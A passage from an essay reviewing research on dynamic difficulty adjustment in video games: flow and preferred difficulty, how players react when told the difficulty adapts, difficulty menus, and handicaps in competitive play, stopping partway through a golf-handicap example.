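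Joessel, Pichon and Bavelier (2023) found a larger effect in *A video-game-based method to induce states of high and low flow*. They had people play the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004* at two difficulties. At the matched difficulty, a player had between half and twice as many kills as deaths. The other was three levels harder on the game's eight-level scale. Across three experiments with more than 90 participants, players reported more flow at the matched level, by an average of 1.31 standard deviations. Part of that difference comes from the flow questionnaire itself, which includes questions about whether the challenge matched the player's skill. The experiments also had no version that was too easy, so they can't distinguish an inverted U from a simple preference for easier games.

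Chess studies have compared games against weaker, equal and stronger opponents. Joessel and colleagues describe an experiment in which national and international players faced opponents at their own rating, 400 points above it or 400 points below it, which gave them about a 50, 10 or 90 percent chance of winning, respectively. The players reported the most flow against their equals. In *The Importance of Challenge for the Enjoyment of Intrinsically Motivated, Goal-Directed Activities*, Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi (2012) instead surveyed people after ordinary games of internet chess. People enjoyed close games more than one-sided ones, and games against stronger opponents more than games against weaker ones. According to Lomas and colleagues, enjoyment peaked against opponents rated 262 points higher, when a player had roughly a one-in-five chance of winning.

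That is an odd place for "balance," and the rating system may help explain it. With K at 20, a player facing someone rated 262 points above her gains about 16 points for a win and gives up fewer than 4 for a loss. The players also chose their own opponents and could see the ratings, so those who challenged much stronger players presumably wanted a hard game.

Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and Jalal (2014), in *Enjoying the possibility of defeat*, controlled how close the contest was. Jarrett (2015), in *Why the risk of losing is more fun than an easy win*, reports that they told 72 students they were playing a sword game against a console, when the real opponent was a well-practised researcher hidden nearby. The students enjoyed the game most when they were slightly ahead. In a second study, other students won one game easily twice and another narrowly twice, and 69 percent chose the narrowly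 won game for an extra round. Cutting and colleagues think the hidden researcher made the first study imprecise and open to bias, since a person with a controller can influence much more than the score. Everyone in the second study won both games, so it shows that people can prefer narrow wins to easy ones, but not how either compares with losing.

### Evidence that easier is better

A study by Lomas and colleagues had far more players than any of these experiments. It used *Battleship Numberline*, an online number-estimation game for schoolchildren. In one version, the child learns that a submarine is hidden at 20 on a line from 0 to 100, and clicks where she thinks 20 is. The wider the submarine, the further off she can be and still hit it.

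In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned target sizes to 10,478 sessions of play. Children with the smallest targets hit 29 percent of them and made an average of 12.6 attempts before stopping. Those with the largest targets hit 63 percent and made 17 attempts. Playing time also rose, from 61 seconds to 72. Engagement showed no sign of a peak, but perhaps even the easiest version wasn't easy enough to bore anyone. A second experiment, with almost 70,000 sessions, therefore included targets that covered 40 percent of the line and time limits of up to 30 seconds. The researchers also gave each child a short test first to account for ability. Engagement still never fell as the game got easier.

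These experiments were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But the success rate here is the share of shots that hit, and a child takes a shot every few seconds. Hitting 63 percent of targets isn't much like winning 63 percent of chess games. The game also had no winner or loser, so no session could be a close contest. Most of the children played during school hours, and they might have kept playing an easy game without enjoying it very much because the alternative may have been a worksheet.

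*Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players* (2020) examined commercial data on how often players passed each level of a game and how many of them quit. The relation between the two fitted the finding of Lomas and colleagues better than it fitted an inverted U.

*Is difficulty overrated?*, a follow-up to the maths-game experiments, suggests one reason why chess players and schoolchildren differ. Over 10,472 sessions, the game assigned some players a random difficulty and let others choose. Moderate levels were the most motivating when players chose for themselves, but the easiest level was the most motivating when the game assigned one without telling them.

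Choosing a challenge may make people enjoy it more, since a person who knows a task is hard can take pride in succeeding and excuse herself for failing. But the experiment can't confirm this. It randomly assigned which children could choose, but those children then picked the difficulty themselves. The ones who picked a moderate level may have been keener on maths to begin with, and might have played for longer at any difficulty. The chess survey has the same weakness.

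*Leveling up fun* (2025) also supports the inverted U. It analysed three large sets of game data and ran two small experiments, and found that players preferred intermediate difficulty. Enjoyment also depended on whether players felt successful and on how the difficulty compared with what they expected. That could explain some of the disagreement between studies, because two people with the same chance of winning may feel quite differently about a game if only one of them expected to win.

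### Novelty, suspense and progress

When people do prefer moderate difficulty, they might like something other than the match between their skill and the difficulty, because harder games usually differ from easy ones in other ways too.

One possibility is that players are curious, and a game that gets harder as they improve keeps giving them new situations. Lomas and colleagues could separate novelty from difficulty because some of their sets of fractions were about equally hard but differed in size. Children played longer with a set of 45 fractions than with a set of 6. In a later experiment from *Is difficulty overrated?*, with 5,065 sessions, motivation was highest with a moderate amount of novelty. So there may well be an inverted U for novelty even where there is none for difficulty.

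Suspense is another possible explanation. Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and Jalal found that students felt most competent when they were far ahead but enjoyed themselves more when the result was uncertain, and that suspense accounted for the difference. A third experiment in *Is difficulty overrated?* also found that close games were beneficial. The results of *Explorers vs Owls* are harder to explain this way. The balanced group's games ended within a few coins of a draw, so they should have been the most exciting, but that group enjoyed its games no more than the other groups did. Perhaps two games were too few for people to learn to recognize a close position.

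On the learning-progress account, people enjoy getting better at something. A player has nothing to learn from a very easy task and makes no progress on a hopeless one. She improves fastest somewhere between the two, so her enjoyment peaks there, but it would vanish if she stopped improving or could no longer tell that she was. The player in the enemy-health example can't tell, because she still wins 60 percent of her fights after becoming twice as good.

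Cowley and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for something like this. Nine people played a steering game 40 times each over two to three weeks. They guided a cube between obstacles while it steadily gained speed, and each collision slowed it down, so that the difficulty followed the player's skill automatically. After every run they saw their time and filled in a flow questionnaire. Their times improved along a curve that is steep at first and then flattens. Averaged over the nine players, it is

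predicted time for run n = 223 × n^(−0.066) seconds

The curve predicts 223 seconds for the first run, about 192 for the tenth and about 175 for the fortieth. Reported flow stayed at around 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 as the players improved, but it was higher when a player did better than her own curve predicted. A run of 185 seconds, for example, would have been better than predicted on the tenth attempt but worse than predicted on the fortieth. The pattern held for all nine players, though only weakly for two of them. Being in flow may have caused the good runs, or seeing a good time may have led players to report more flow, so the pattern doesn't establish which came first.

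The account also explains why Cutting and colleagues found so little, since their computer opponent cancelled out any progress a player made. Players whose margins improved did not enjoy the game more, but because the program steered the margin toward a fixed target, a change in the margin is weak evidence of whether a player got better.

The results from *Battleship Numberline* are harder to reconcile with the idea that people enjoy making progress. Among children who kept playing for at least 30 attempts, those with small targets improved faster than those with large ones. But small targets also made children stop sooner. The idea could still hold if people only enjoy progress they can see. A child who misses seven targets out of ten mostly sees misses, even if each one lands a little closer than the last.

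All of this supports Guo and colleagues' complaint that DDA research relies too heavily on flow. If people enjoy novelty or progress, then balancing difficulty against skill is at best an indirect way to provide it, and a program that keeps that balance constant can eliminate the progress. Guo and colleagues instead defined DDA in terms of game difficulty and proposed a six-step design process built around the designer's goal. A horror game meant to frighten and a game meant to teach fractions would then not need the same target. *Emotion- and Performance-in-the-Loop* (2026), a study of an adaptive exercise game, still relies on flow. It starts from the claim that players experience immersive enjoyment only when the challenge matches their skill.

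### Telling an AI to keep its user in flow

If a company tells its AI tutor or chess opponent to keep the user in flow, someone, or the AI itself, has to turn that instruction into a measurable target. The target could reasonably be a draw, a 50 percent chance of winning or an 80 percent success rate, and these produce very different lessons and games. None of the experiments gives a strong reason to prefer one of these targets for a new activity.

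The program can't easily check whether it has succeeded either. Joessel and colleagues note that asking people whether they are in flow interrupts it. They also tried measuring flow through heart activity, breathing and skin conductance, but these signals distinguished only playing from resting, not high flow from low flow. A tutor that monitored a student's pulse could probably detect that she was working, but not whether she was absorbed.

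That leaves behaviour, and the easiest behaviour to measure is how long people play. An AI that experimented on the users of *Battleship Numberline* to maximize playing time would learn to make the targets bigger. Playing time would rise, and the company might take this as proof that the children were in flow, although they would be learning more slowly.

The case for matching difficulty to skill is even weaker for work. Durcan, Holland and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A framework for neurophysiological experiments on flow states*, cite a meta-analysis in which this balance was more than twice as strongly correlated with flow in leisure as in work or education. They add that flow also depends on whether people chose the activity and care about it. Csikszentmihalyi developed the idea of flow from interviews with climbers, dancers and other experts who had devoted much of their lives to their activity.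 An assistant that makes a spreadsheet slightly harder for an accountant does not reproduce that choice or devotion.

A more promising instruction would be to let the user pick the difficulty, vary the tasks, and show her how she is doing compared with last month. A chess program could stay at a rating of 1400 until she beats it regularly, then offer to move up, so that her improvement shows in her results. Its games would be less balanced than those of a program that steers every game toward a draw. An experiment could test whether people would enjoy it more. Cutting and colleagues suggest starting by using their adaptive opponent to give different players different rates of improvement, then seeing who has the most fun.

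## How do players react when they learn that the difficulty is managed?

The first problem with DDA that Ernest Adams lists in his Game Developer column is that players feel patronized when they find out about the adjustment. Some players hate it, he writes, because they want to beat something very hard, even if they die 500 times on the way. Another Game Developer article repeats the warning and adds that these players no longer feel respected as adults who can take on a challenge. This is weak confirmation, because the article quotes the same sentence from Andrew Glassner and seems to draw on Adams's column. Both articles rest on professional experience rather than data.

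A player can learn about the adjustment before, during or after play, and the timing affects what the news means to her. If she learns beforehand, she can still decide not to play. During play, the news explains something odd, such as an enemy that suddenly seems weaker. Afterwards, it changes what she thinks she achieved. Researchers have mostly studied the first situation, which they can create with one sentence in the instructions. Adams's warning is about the other two.

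### Before play: an AI that did not exist

Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, tested how players react when they are falsely told that a game adapts to them. Twenty-one students each played two 20-minute sessions of *Don't Starve*, a survival game in which players gather materials and avoid monsters on a map generated at random for each game. The researchers said that in one session an adaptive AI would adjust the world to the student's performance, and they kept the description vague so that players could imagine the rest. Both sessions were actually the ordinary random game.

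Players still found the session with the imaginary AI more immersive. On a questionnaire scored from 31 to 155, they averaged 119.9 in that session and 111.9 in the other. They felt more involved and more cut off from the world around them, but not significantly more challenged. The researchers varied the order of the sessions between players, and the order made no significant difference. GameSkinny reported incorrectly that everyone played the random version first and the "adaptive" version second, which would have been a serious flaw because people may become more immersed just by getting used to a game.

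Eleven players thought the AI had made the game harder and ten thought it had made it easier, but their comments show that each was attributing a run of luck to the AI. One player had avoided insect nests and then seemed to find them everywhere. On the first night a spider ran away from the same player, and when three attacked on the second night, the player took this for a change of tactics.

How firmly they believed in the AI is less certain. Denisova and Cairns write that all the players ended the experiment convinced and were surprised to learn the truth. But only ten had answered that the game adapted to them, five had answered that it didn't, and two said afterwards that they had been sceptical. The announcement also had a much larger effect on players who had never heard of adaptive AI, but there were only five of them, so that result may not replicate.

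Asking people to compare two sessions encourages them to find a difference, so Denisova and Cairns ran a second study in which 40 people each played only one main session. Half were told about the adaptive AI and half were told nothing. The group that was told scored 124.2 for immersion and the other group 116.0, a difference of about 0.8 of a standard deviation. With 20 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 points. They had found a gap of almost the same size in their earlier experiment with *Nightmares*, where a real program sped up or slowed down the timer. The games differ too much for an exact comparison, but a false announcement seems to have increased immersion about as much as a working adjustment.

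The study is less clear about enjoyment. The text reports that players who expected an AI enjoyed the game more, but their printed average is lower than the other players' (4.25 against 4.60). The difference wasn't statistically significant either way. The comparison group also wasn't told about any feature. A third group told about, say, an improved weather system would have shown whether players respond to adaptation in particular or to any promising new feature.

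If a company tells pupils that its AI tutor adapts to them and then asks how absorbed they were, the announcement alone may produce good ratings. In a fair test, the company would say the same thing to a comparison group whose tutor doesn't adapt. Denisova and Cairns go further and recommend experiments in which neither the players nor the researchers who deal with them know which version each player has.

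### When the adaptation is real

A false announcement can't disappoint players who never find out it is false, but a player who knows that the clock really does run faster when she does well may resent it or keep checking it. So Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, predicted that players would be less immersed the more they knew about a real adaptation.

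They tested this on 120 people with the same shooting game, *Nightmares*. Half of the players had the adjusted timer and half had an accurate one. Within each half, a third heard nothing about the timer, a third heard that it adjusted to their performance, and a third also heard how it did so. What players heard about the adjustment was false if they had the accurate timer.

Contrary to the prediction, players with the full explanation were significantly more immersed than players who knew nothing. Those with the partial explanation came in between and did not differ significantly from either group. The real adjustment also raised immersion, whether or not players knew about it.

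The second experiment used a longer game and a more typical kind of adjustment. In *Trick or Treat*, written for the study, a girl collects candy that monsters have stolen. Players who picked up most of the candy on one level got a harder version of the next, and those who picked up only the minimum got an easier one. Each death also lowered the difficulty by a step. Sixty people played for two ten-minute periods, half of them with the adjustment and half without. The researchers told some players in each half that the game adapted to them, but not exactly how.

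The table shows how much immersion rose in each of these experiments, in standard deviations. The figures are approximate because most come from converting the published test results. For *Nightmares*, the effect of information is the difference between a full explanation and none.

| Game | Players | Effect of information | Effect of real adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Starve* (one session each) | 40 | 0.8 | The game had none |
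| *Nightmares* | 120 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| *Trick or Treat* | 60 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In both of the 2019 experiments, the benefits of information and adjustment roughly added together. Denisova and Cairns found no significant interaction between the two, so there was no sign that knowing about the adjustment took away its benefit. But their samples were too small to rule this out. *Nightmares* had 20 players for each combination of timer and information. An experiment that small might well miss a difference as large as 0.9 of a standard deviation between how much a full explanation helped players with the adjusted timer and how much it helped the others.

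Still, these results count against the simplest version of Adams's warning. The fully informed players of *Nightmares* knew how the clock was adjusted for people who fell behind and, according to Denisova and Cairns, considered the help fair. Many players of *Trick or Treat* thought similar help would improve other single-player games, though they had reservations about using it in games between people.

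The results also bear on how much a designer should disclose. Adams would tell players that the adjustment exists, so they can turn it off, but keep the details secret so nobody can exploit them. Some players of *Nightmares* did try to use the rule to gain extra time, and knowing the rule does not seem to have spoiled the game for them. But players gain little by exploiting a single 90-second game. They have a much better reason to lose on purpose in a game that offers rewards over several weeks, so keeping the rule secret may matter more there.

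Denisova and Cairns think information makes players more immersed by making them curious. Players who know about an adaptation look for it, so they think harder about the game. As evidence, they say that cognitive involvement was the only part of immersion that information raised in both experiments. Their figures don't support this. For *Trick or Treat*, the published p-value for cognitive involvement is 0.008, but the test statistic printed next to it corresponds to about 0.08, which isn't significant. Information did raise players' sense of control and their detachment from their surroundings in both experiments. That fits at least as well with the explanation that people feel more secure in a game when they expect it to respond to how they are doing.

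If curiosity were the only cause, the effect should fade once players stop looking for the adaptation. It didn't fade in *Trick or Treat*, where informed players were still more immersed after 20 minutes. But players have little time to lose interest in 20 minutes, and many games take 20 hours or more to finish.

### During play: noticing and imagining

Players are bad at noticing adjustment. In the first timer experiment, nobody reported noticing the altered clock. Players of *Trick or Treat* often missed the changes too, although the game was altering the girl's own health and strength. Adams advises designers never to do this. He thinks players rightly feel they have earned their power, so a game should get harder through stronger opponents. If a player is doing well and her sniper rifle suddenly stops shooting straight, he warns, she will hate the designer for it. Perhaps the players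 of *Trick or Treat* didn't mind because the changes came between levels, so their abilities never changed in the middle of play.

Players also perceive adjustment that isn't there. In the second *Don't Starve* study, both groups rated statements about the game from 1 to 5. The players who expected an AI gave an average of 3.2 to the statement that the game changed when they were doing too well or too badly. The players who had heard nothing about AI gave that statement an average of 1.9, but they gave 3.05 to the statement that the game produced things according to their character's needs, even though it was placing those things at random.

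Once players know that some games secretly help them, they can suspect any game of it, which is a problem for designers who don't adjust anything. Someone who beats a boss on her twelfth attempt may wonder whether the game weakened it after the eleventh. Even if it didn't, she can't be sure she earned the victory. The developer could state publicly that the game has no hidden adjustment, but this only helps players who read the statement and believe it.

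There is less evidence on how players feel when they correctly notice an adjustment in the middle of a game. In a survey of the research, Murphy and Bourazeri write that a lack of transparency about DDA can frustrate players and make a game seem less fair. They add that explainable AI, meaning methods that make a program's decisions understandable, remains largely unexplored in this area. Explainable AI would show players what the program changed and why, whereas Adams wants the changes to be small and frequent so that players won't see them.

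Experiments support telling players that the difficulty adapts, but only at the start. An explanation during play interrupts the game, and its timing also changes what it means. "This game adapts to you" is a neutral description in a manual, but when it appears after a player's fifth death, it is also a comment on how she is playing.

Lusty's small student project, *When should assistance in Games be emphasised?*, compared hidden help with visible help. Participants played three versions of a simple 3D game about jumping between platforms: one with no assistance, one with hidden assistance and one that showed the assistance openly. An example of hidden assistance is "coyote time", which lets a player jump for a fraction of a second after she has run off the edge of a platform. Coyote time isn't DDA, because it doesn't depend on how well the player is doing, but it also gives her credit for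 a jump she would otherwise have missed.

The hidden assistance improved both the players' experience and their opinion of their own skill. When the assistance was visible, some players felt empowered, while others found the game less engaging because it directed them too much. Everyone played the version without assistance first, so practice could explain why the later versions felt better. That doesn't affect the comparison between hidden and visible assistance, because Lusty randomized their order. But visible assistance can add signs or instructions to the screen, and players may have disliked the clutter rather than the knowledge that they were getting help.

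Lusty's result seems to be the opposite of the one in *Nightmares*, where players who knew more were more immersed. The difference may come from what the players saw during play. Players of *Nightmares* read or heard about the adjustment once and then played. A game that keeps pointing out its assistance reminds the player of it every time she needs help.

### After play: what the player thinks she achieved

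Learning that the difficulty was managed after finishing a game can't make a player less immersed in it, but it can change how proud she is of finishing and whether she wants to play again. None of the experiments with announcements measured either effect. Denisova and Cairns's questionnaire covers involvement, detachment from the real world, challenge and control, and a player could score highly on all of them without feeling proud of finishing.

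Many people had finished *Resident Evil 4* before the strategy guide revealed its hidden difficulty adjustment. A survey of those players would have been more informative than any of these experiments, because they had played for many hours before they could find out.

The closest thing to a survey on this question is a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, *Dynamic difficulty adjustment in single-player games*. Participants played a game with a simple DDA system. Some knew about the system in advance, and others learned about it only afterwards. The thesis focuses particularly on achievers, its term for competitive players, who would presumably mind the adjustment most. Of the achievers who learned about it after the game, 22.6 percent felt that it diminished their sense of achievement.

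Adams is right that some players mind, but more than three quarters of the group most likely to mind did not report feeling diminished. The exact figure of 22.6 percent is unreliable because the group may have been small. It could have been as few as 31 people, 7 of whom felt diminished, and with a group of that size the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 41 percent. People playing a simple game in a controlled experiment also have little to be proud of, so they have less to lose than someone who has spent three weeks on a boss.

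Players who knew about the adjustment in advance found the game 15 percent more challenging than those who didn't. This suggests that knowing about help doesn't necessarily make a game feel easy, perhaps because players expect an adaptive game to make things harder for them. Denisova and Cairns found that telling players about the adjustment had no effect on how challenging they found *Nightmares*. In *Trick or Treat*, it had a significant effect in the first ten minutes but not in the second ten. The thesis recommends that companies mention DDA in their marketing, so that people who dislike it can buy something else.

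A player's reaction should also depend on exactly what she learns. Suppose two people finish a game in which normal enemy health is 100. One fought enemies at 130 for most of the game because she was winning so often, and the other fought enemies at 70. If the developer tells them only that the game adapts, both have reason to doubt their victory. If the developer also gives them their own numbers, the first player learns that she did better than she thought, and the second learns that she had a great deal of help. Adams's warning is about players like the second, who find out that a game went easy on them. But many systems also make the game harder, and players who got the harder version could be pleased to find out.

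Telling players about the adjustments before they start avoids part of this problem. A player who knows that the enemies may get weaker can take it into account each time she wins, whereas one who finds out at the end has to reconsider all her victories and usually can't tell which of them involved help. A record of the adjustments that players could check if they wanted would let her identify the fights she won at full difficulty.

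To find out how much a late discovery hurts, researchers could give people a long game to play at home for several weeks, wait until they had beaten something difficult, and then tell a random half of them about the adjustment. They could ask everyone how proud they were, but seeing who started the next game would reveal more. The experiment would be slow and expensive, and the researchers would have to deceive people for weeks about something they cared about. That may be why most studies use short sessions and give the information at the beginning.

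### Choosing for oneself

People who feel patronized may object less to the help than to someone else deciding they needed it. If so, letting players set the difficulty themselves should solve the problem. In *How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?*, Smeddinck, Mandryk and colleagues (2016) tested how much this control matters.

In the first of two studies, 40 people each played three versions of a game in which a bird flaps upward, collects objects and tries to keep its balance. Each round lasted a minute. In one version, players chose among five difficulty levels from a menu before every round. In another, they chose the level within the game by setting how long a jetpack would boost the bird at the start, and a longer boost made the round harder. In the third, the program set the difficulty based on the player's last five rounds.

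The second study used *fl0w*, in which the player steers a small creature through layers of water and eats other organisms. Its designer, Jenova Chen, had argued that opening a menu interrupts immersion, so he let players choose the difficulty by what they eat. A special red food takes the creature down to a harder layer, and a blue one takes it up to an easier layer. Smeddinck and colleagues compared this method with a menu and with automatic adjustment in a study of 18 players.

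They measured autonomy, which is the feeling of acting by one's own choice, along with enjoyment and several other aspects of the experience. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Choice within the game | Menu | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, bird game | 3.07 | 2.90 | 2.68 |
| Autonomy, *fl0w* | 3.06 | 3.17 | 2.84 |
| Enjoyment, bird game | 3.34 | 3.38 | 3.30 |
| Enjoyment, *fl0w* | 3.67 | 3.82 | 3.64 |

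Automatic adjustment gave players the least autonomy in both games. Autonomy was significantly lower than with the jetpack in the bird game, and significantly lower than with the menu in *fl0w*. But this did not make the games significantly less enjoyable. Smeddinck and colleagues also found no support for Chen's concern about menus, since players were about equally immersed in all three versions. Chasing the special food in *fl0w* took more effort than using the menu.

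In interviews about the bird game, three-quarters of the participants said they liked being able to change the settings. Of the fifteen who gave an opinion on automatic adjustment, nine were positive and six were rather negative. When participants ranked the three versions, the differences weren't significant. People seem to like having the choice in principle but enjoy a game about as much without it, at least when a round lasts only a minute.

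The results also don't show whether players need actual control or only the impression of it. Smeddinck and colleagues included a fourth version of the bird game with a menu that did nothing, but they left its results out of the paper for lack of space. That version could have shown whether a false menu works as well as a false AI. But it always came last, so tiredness or practice might have affected the ratings.

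Control can matter in ways that enjoyment ratings don't capture. In experiments by Lomas and colleagues, moderate difficulty was the most motivating only when players had picked it themselves. A player's choice also provides information that performance doesn't. Adams always starts on easy because he is busy and wants to see as much of a game as possible in a short time. If a program adjusted the difficulty based on his performance, his comfortable wins would lead it to make the game harder, which he doesn't want.

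Difficulty menus have critics too. An article on Game Developer says that choosing a difficulty takes players out of the experience. It uses the designer Jesse Schell's comparison to deciding how scary the yeti should be before getting on a ride at Disneyland. Schell thinks that people want to relax and trust that someone has made the ride for them. The article also warns that difficulty levels can make players feel inadequate. This is close to the complaint about DDA, except that a menu makes the player declare her weakness before the game has started.

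Several commercial games offer help as an option that players can see and turn off. Adams recommends this approach and cites *Lego Star Wars II*, which had both automatic adjustment that players could turn off and difficulty levels that they could choose. He concedes that not every studio can afford to build both.

Lusty describes another example, Smart Steering in the *Mario Kart* racing games, which keeps a beginner's kart on the road and away from hazards. An antenna on the kart shows that the feature is on, so players know when the game is helping them steer. They can then aim to drive equally well with it turned off.

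Making Smart Steering visible also has a practical benefit. The feature keeps players on the road, but some of the best shortcuts are off it. A player who didn't know about the feature would try to take a shortcut, feel the kart pull back, and probably blame the controls. The antenna lets her work out what is happening and turn the feature off. Similarly, if an AI writing assistant quietly simplifies a pupil's tasks and she wants to try something harder, she has to know what it is doing before she can ask it to stop.

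A choice of difficulty is not right for every game. Savela (2026), in *Difficulty of Video Game Difficulty*, reviewed articles from the Game Developer site and concluded that whether it is right depends on the experience the designer wants to create. A designer who wants all players to struggle with the same obstacle, and to know that everyone else did too, has a reason to offer no assistance.

As a compromise, the program can suggest a change and let the player decide. Pournasir describes an experiment that compares this with automatic adjustment in short platform games. The player keeps control and always knows when the difficulty has changed, but timing is again a problem. Offering to make the game easier after she has died several times implies that she needs help, just when she is most likely to take offence. She can refuse, but she may still feel patronized. If the game instead describes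 its assistance before play starts and leaves the switch in a menu, she can find it when she wants it.

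## Why do competitors object to help that a lone player accepts?

When the enemies in *Half-Life* shoot less accurately at a struggling player, nobody else is worse off. In a match between two people, the same kind of help can make the other person lose. According to *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (2025), some players think cheating can only exist in relation to another player, so they don't mind hacks in a single-player game. Others count even a walkthrough or a friend's help as cheating, whether or not anyone else is playing.

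Suppose Ana usually beats Ben by 20 hits to 12 in a shooting game. The game then starts assisting Ben's aim, which adds 9 hits to his total, and he wins 21 to 20. Ana loses despite playing as well as usual. Ben can't tell which of his hits he would have made without help, and the result no longer shows which of them played better that day. A lone player who gets a health pack may also doubt her victory, but the help she got didn't make another player lose.

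### Does it matter whether the players know?

Researchers who wanted closer matches in shooting games first looked for help that was hard to notice. Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues (2011) argued in *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play* that traditional ways of balancing a contest can be too obvious and can change the nature of the game. They proposed helping the weaker player aim instead, for example with an area cursor, which registers a hit anywhere within a small region rather than at a single point.

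*Player Balancing for First-Person Shooter Games* (Vicencio-Moreira, 2016) found that two subtle forms of help, area cursors and bullets that bend toward the target, were each too weak to make matches closer in a realistic shooting game. One of the methods that did work combined bending bullets with changes to the damage from each shot and an icon showing where the opponent was, even behind an obstacle. Players of all skill levels enjoyed these closer games more, though a player who saw the icon probably noticed that she was getting help.

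In *How Disclosing Skill Assistance Affects Play Experience in a Multiplayer First-Person Shooter Game*, Depping, Mandryk and colleagues (2016) asked whether help has to be kept secret from players. Gonçalves, Barros and colleagues (2024), in *The Trick is to Stay Behind?*, cite this experiment as one of several suggesting that telling players about the help may do no harm. Telling them can even make a match seem fairer, because they can then adapt to the help.

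A later paper, *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?* (Sako, Ikeda and colleagues, 2025), studied competitive video games in which people with and without disabilities play each other. Four players with upper-limb disabilities and five able-bodied players fought one-on-one matches in a shooting game written for the study. The game could pull a player's crosshair toward the opponent at one of three strengths, depending on the player's skill. The researchers separately varied whether this assistance was on and whether they disclosed that.

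Without assistance, the able-bodied players outscored the disabled players by an average of 556 points. Assistance cut that average gap to between 282 and 344 points, a reduction of 38 to 49 percent. The disabled players won three to five matches with assistance and at most one without. Both groups rated the assisted matches as fairer and more enjoyable, even though assistance had reduced the able-bodied players' lead.

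Disclosing assistance made no notable difference to scores or ratings, but seven of the nine players said in interviews that games should disclose it. The disabled players saw no need to hide theirs. Able-bodied novices wanted to know about it because knowing would make losing easier to accept. The skilled able-bodied players didn't mind whether it was disclosed, since they expected to win regardless.

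With nine players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of disclosure. Everyone could also understand why the players with disabilities were given help, and an opponent might be less generous to someone who simply hasn't practised. Sako and colleagues found a hint of this when they showed 29 spectators recordings of the matches. Able-bodied spectators judged the unassisted matches more harshly than disabled spectators did, perhaps because they assumed disabled people need support.

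*Towards Handicapping for Online Competitive Video Games* (Gordon, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten experiments, found that handicaps generally narrowed the gap in scores without making games less enjoyable, and weaker players often enjoyed them more. Telling players about the handicap didn't reduce enjoyment either, and in several experiments the players who knew about it felt more competent.

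Competitors object much less in experiments than the usual advice to designers suggests. One reason may be that the result of an experimental match usually matters little to the players. Losing to an assisted stranger in a laboratory doesn't lower a player's rating, and nobody she knows will hear about it.

### Who gets the credit?

Psychologists call the explanation a person gives for a result an attribution. Ben can attribute his win to his own skill, to Ana's mistakes, to luck or to the aim assistance. If the game tells both players about the assistance, Ana has an excuse for losing and Ben can take less credit for winning. Disclosure can therefore be good for the loser and bad for the winner, and an average over both players may show no effect.

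Some research supports each half of this. The novices who told Sako and colleagues that disclosure would help them accept defeat wanted an excuse for losing. Gonçalves and colleagues, however, cite studies in which weaker players who knew about the help had lower self-esteem, less motivation or less sense of achievement.

The size of the help matters too. *Human-Computer Interaction with Adaptable & Adaptive Motion-based Games for Health* (2020) compares ways to balance games played with body movements. Adjusting the timing brought the scores closest together, but the weaker players won no more often. Adjusting the score directly let them win more games, and they ended up outscoring the stronger players. With the timing adjustment, the stronger player still wins and the weaker one loses by a respectable margin, whereas with the score adjustment, the winner may well owe her win to the help.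 Losing can be especially hard on players' self-esteem when the difference between them is physical rather than a matter of practice, because everyone can see it and they can do little about it.

How people explain a result also depends on whether they won, as a card game with about 1,000 online participants showed. In one version, the winner of each round traded weak cards for the loser's strong ones before the next, so whoever was ahead tended to stay ahead. In another, the players exchanged cards at random. TheScienceBreaker's *It's not just how the game is played* reports that everyone received $2.50, and whoever had done better after seven rounds received another $5. The players then said whether the game had been fair and whether luck, skill or the rules had mattered most.

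When the exchange was even, winners tended to credit talent and losers tended to blame luck. The Associated Press (2019) reported that when the rules favored the winners, most of them still called the game fair even though they knew about the advantage, but the losers did not call it fair. Players' answers about whether a handicap is fair will therefore partly reflect who has been winning. A company would learn more by asking before the match, when neither player knows the result.

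### What strong and weak players want

*The Impact of Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment on Player Experience in Video Games* (Vang, 2021) describes a survey by Baldwin, Johnson and Wyeth in which about 150 players judged various kinds of help in competitive games without playing a match. One example is the blue shell in *Mario Kart*, which a trailing player can receive and use to slow down the leader. The players answered both as someone doing well and as someone doing badly.

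Players preferred help that could be used only once and took some skill to benefit from when they were the strong players, but liked repeated help that they didn't have to earn when they were the weak ones. If the same person wants less help when she is ahead and more when she is behind, the disagreement between strong and weak players is at least partly self-interest. That makes it hard to settle by majority vote, since each player's preference changes with her position.

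They did agree that both sides should know about the help. A weak player could then make better use of it and judge how good she was, and a strong player could allow for it in her tactics. They also agreed that the game should give it automatically, because some players would abuse the option to choose it, and choosing it would amount to admitting weakness. Most players of Smeddinck and colleagues' bird game liked changing the settings themselves, but they played alone, and asking for an easier game is less embarrassing when no opponent is watching.

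Yet Gonçalves and colleagues found that taking decisions away from competitors can also spoil a game. They had eight pairs race each other with seven kinds of handicap, including boosts, extra obstacles and a handbrake that the game applied. Some helped the player who was behind, others hindered the leader, and they differed in how much skill a player needed to benefit from them. Players favored handicaps that still depended on skill, because a win then felt like an achievement. They could also enjoy the others if they made a comeback possible without guaranteeing it. Interfering directly with a player's controls could make the game worse for that player.

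The two findings are easier to reconcile if "who decides" is treated as several questions. Gonçalves and colleagues separate the decision to have a handicap at all from the decisions about when it takes effect and how strong it is. In *Ultimate Chicken Horse*, a party game about building and running obstacle courses, the players can agree that one of them will get, say, 10 percent more points for each successful run. The program then applies the bonus automatically, so nobody has to ask for help during the game.

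The other design choices are when the handicap applies, which players it affects, how strong its effect is, how much that strength depends on skill, how visible it is, and what information the program uses. Two handicaps that produce equally close scores can differ on all of these.

### Golf handicaps and Go stones

Golfers and Go players have accepted large handicaps for generations. In golf, the lowest score wins, and a handicap is the number of strokes a player subtracts from her score. The handicap system used in most countries since 2020 averages the best eight of a player's last twenty rounds, after adjusting for the difficulty of each course.

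Suppose Ana and Ben play on a course of standard difficulty, where an expert would need 72 strokes. Ben averages 95, and his best eight rounds average 91, so his handicap is 91 − 72 = 19. Ana averages 76 and her best eight rounds average 74, so hers is 2. If both have an ordinary day, the results are

Ana: 76 − 2 = 74

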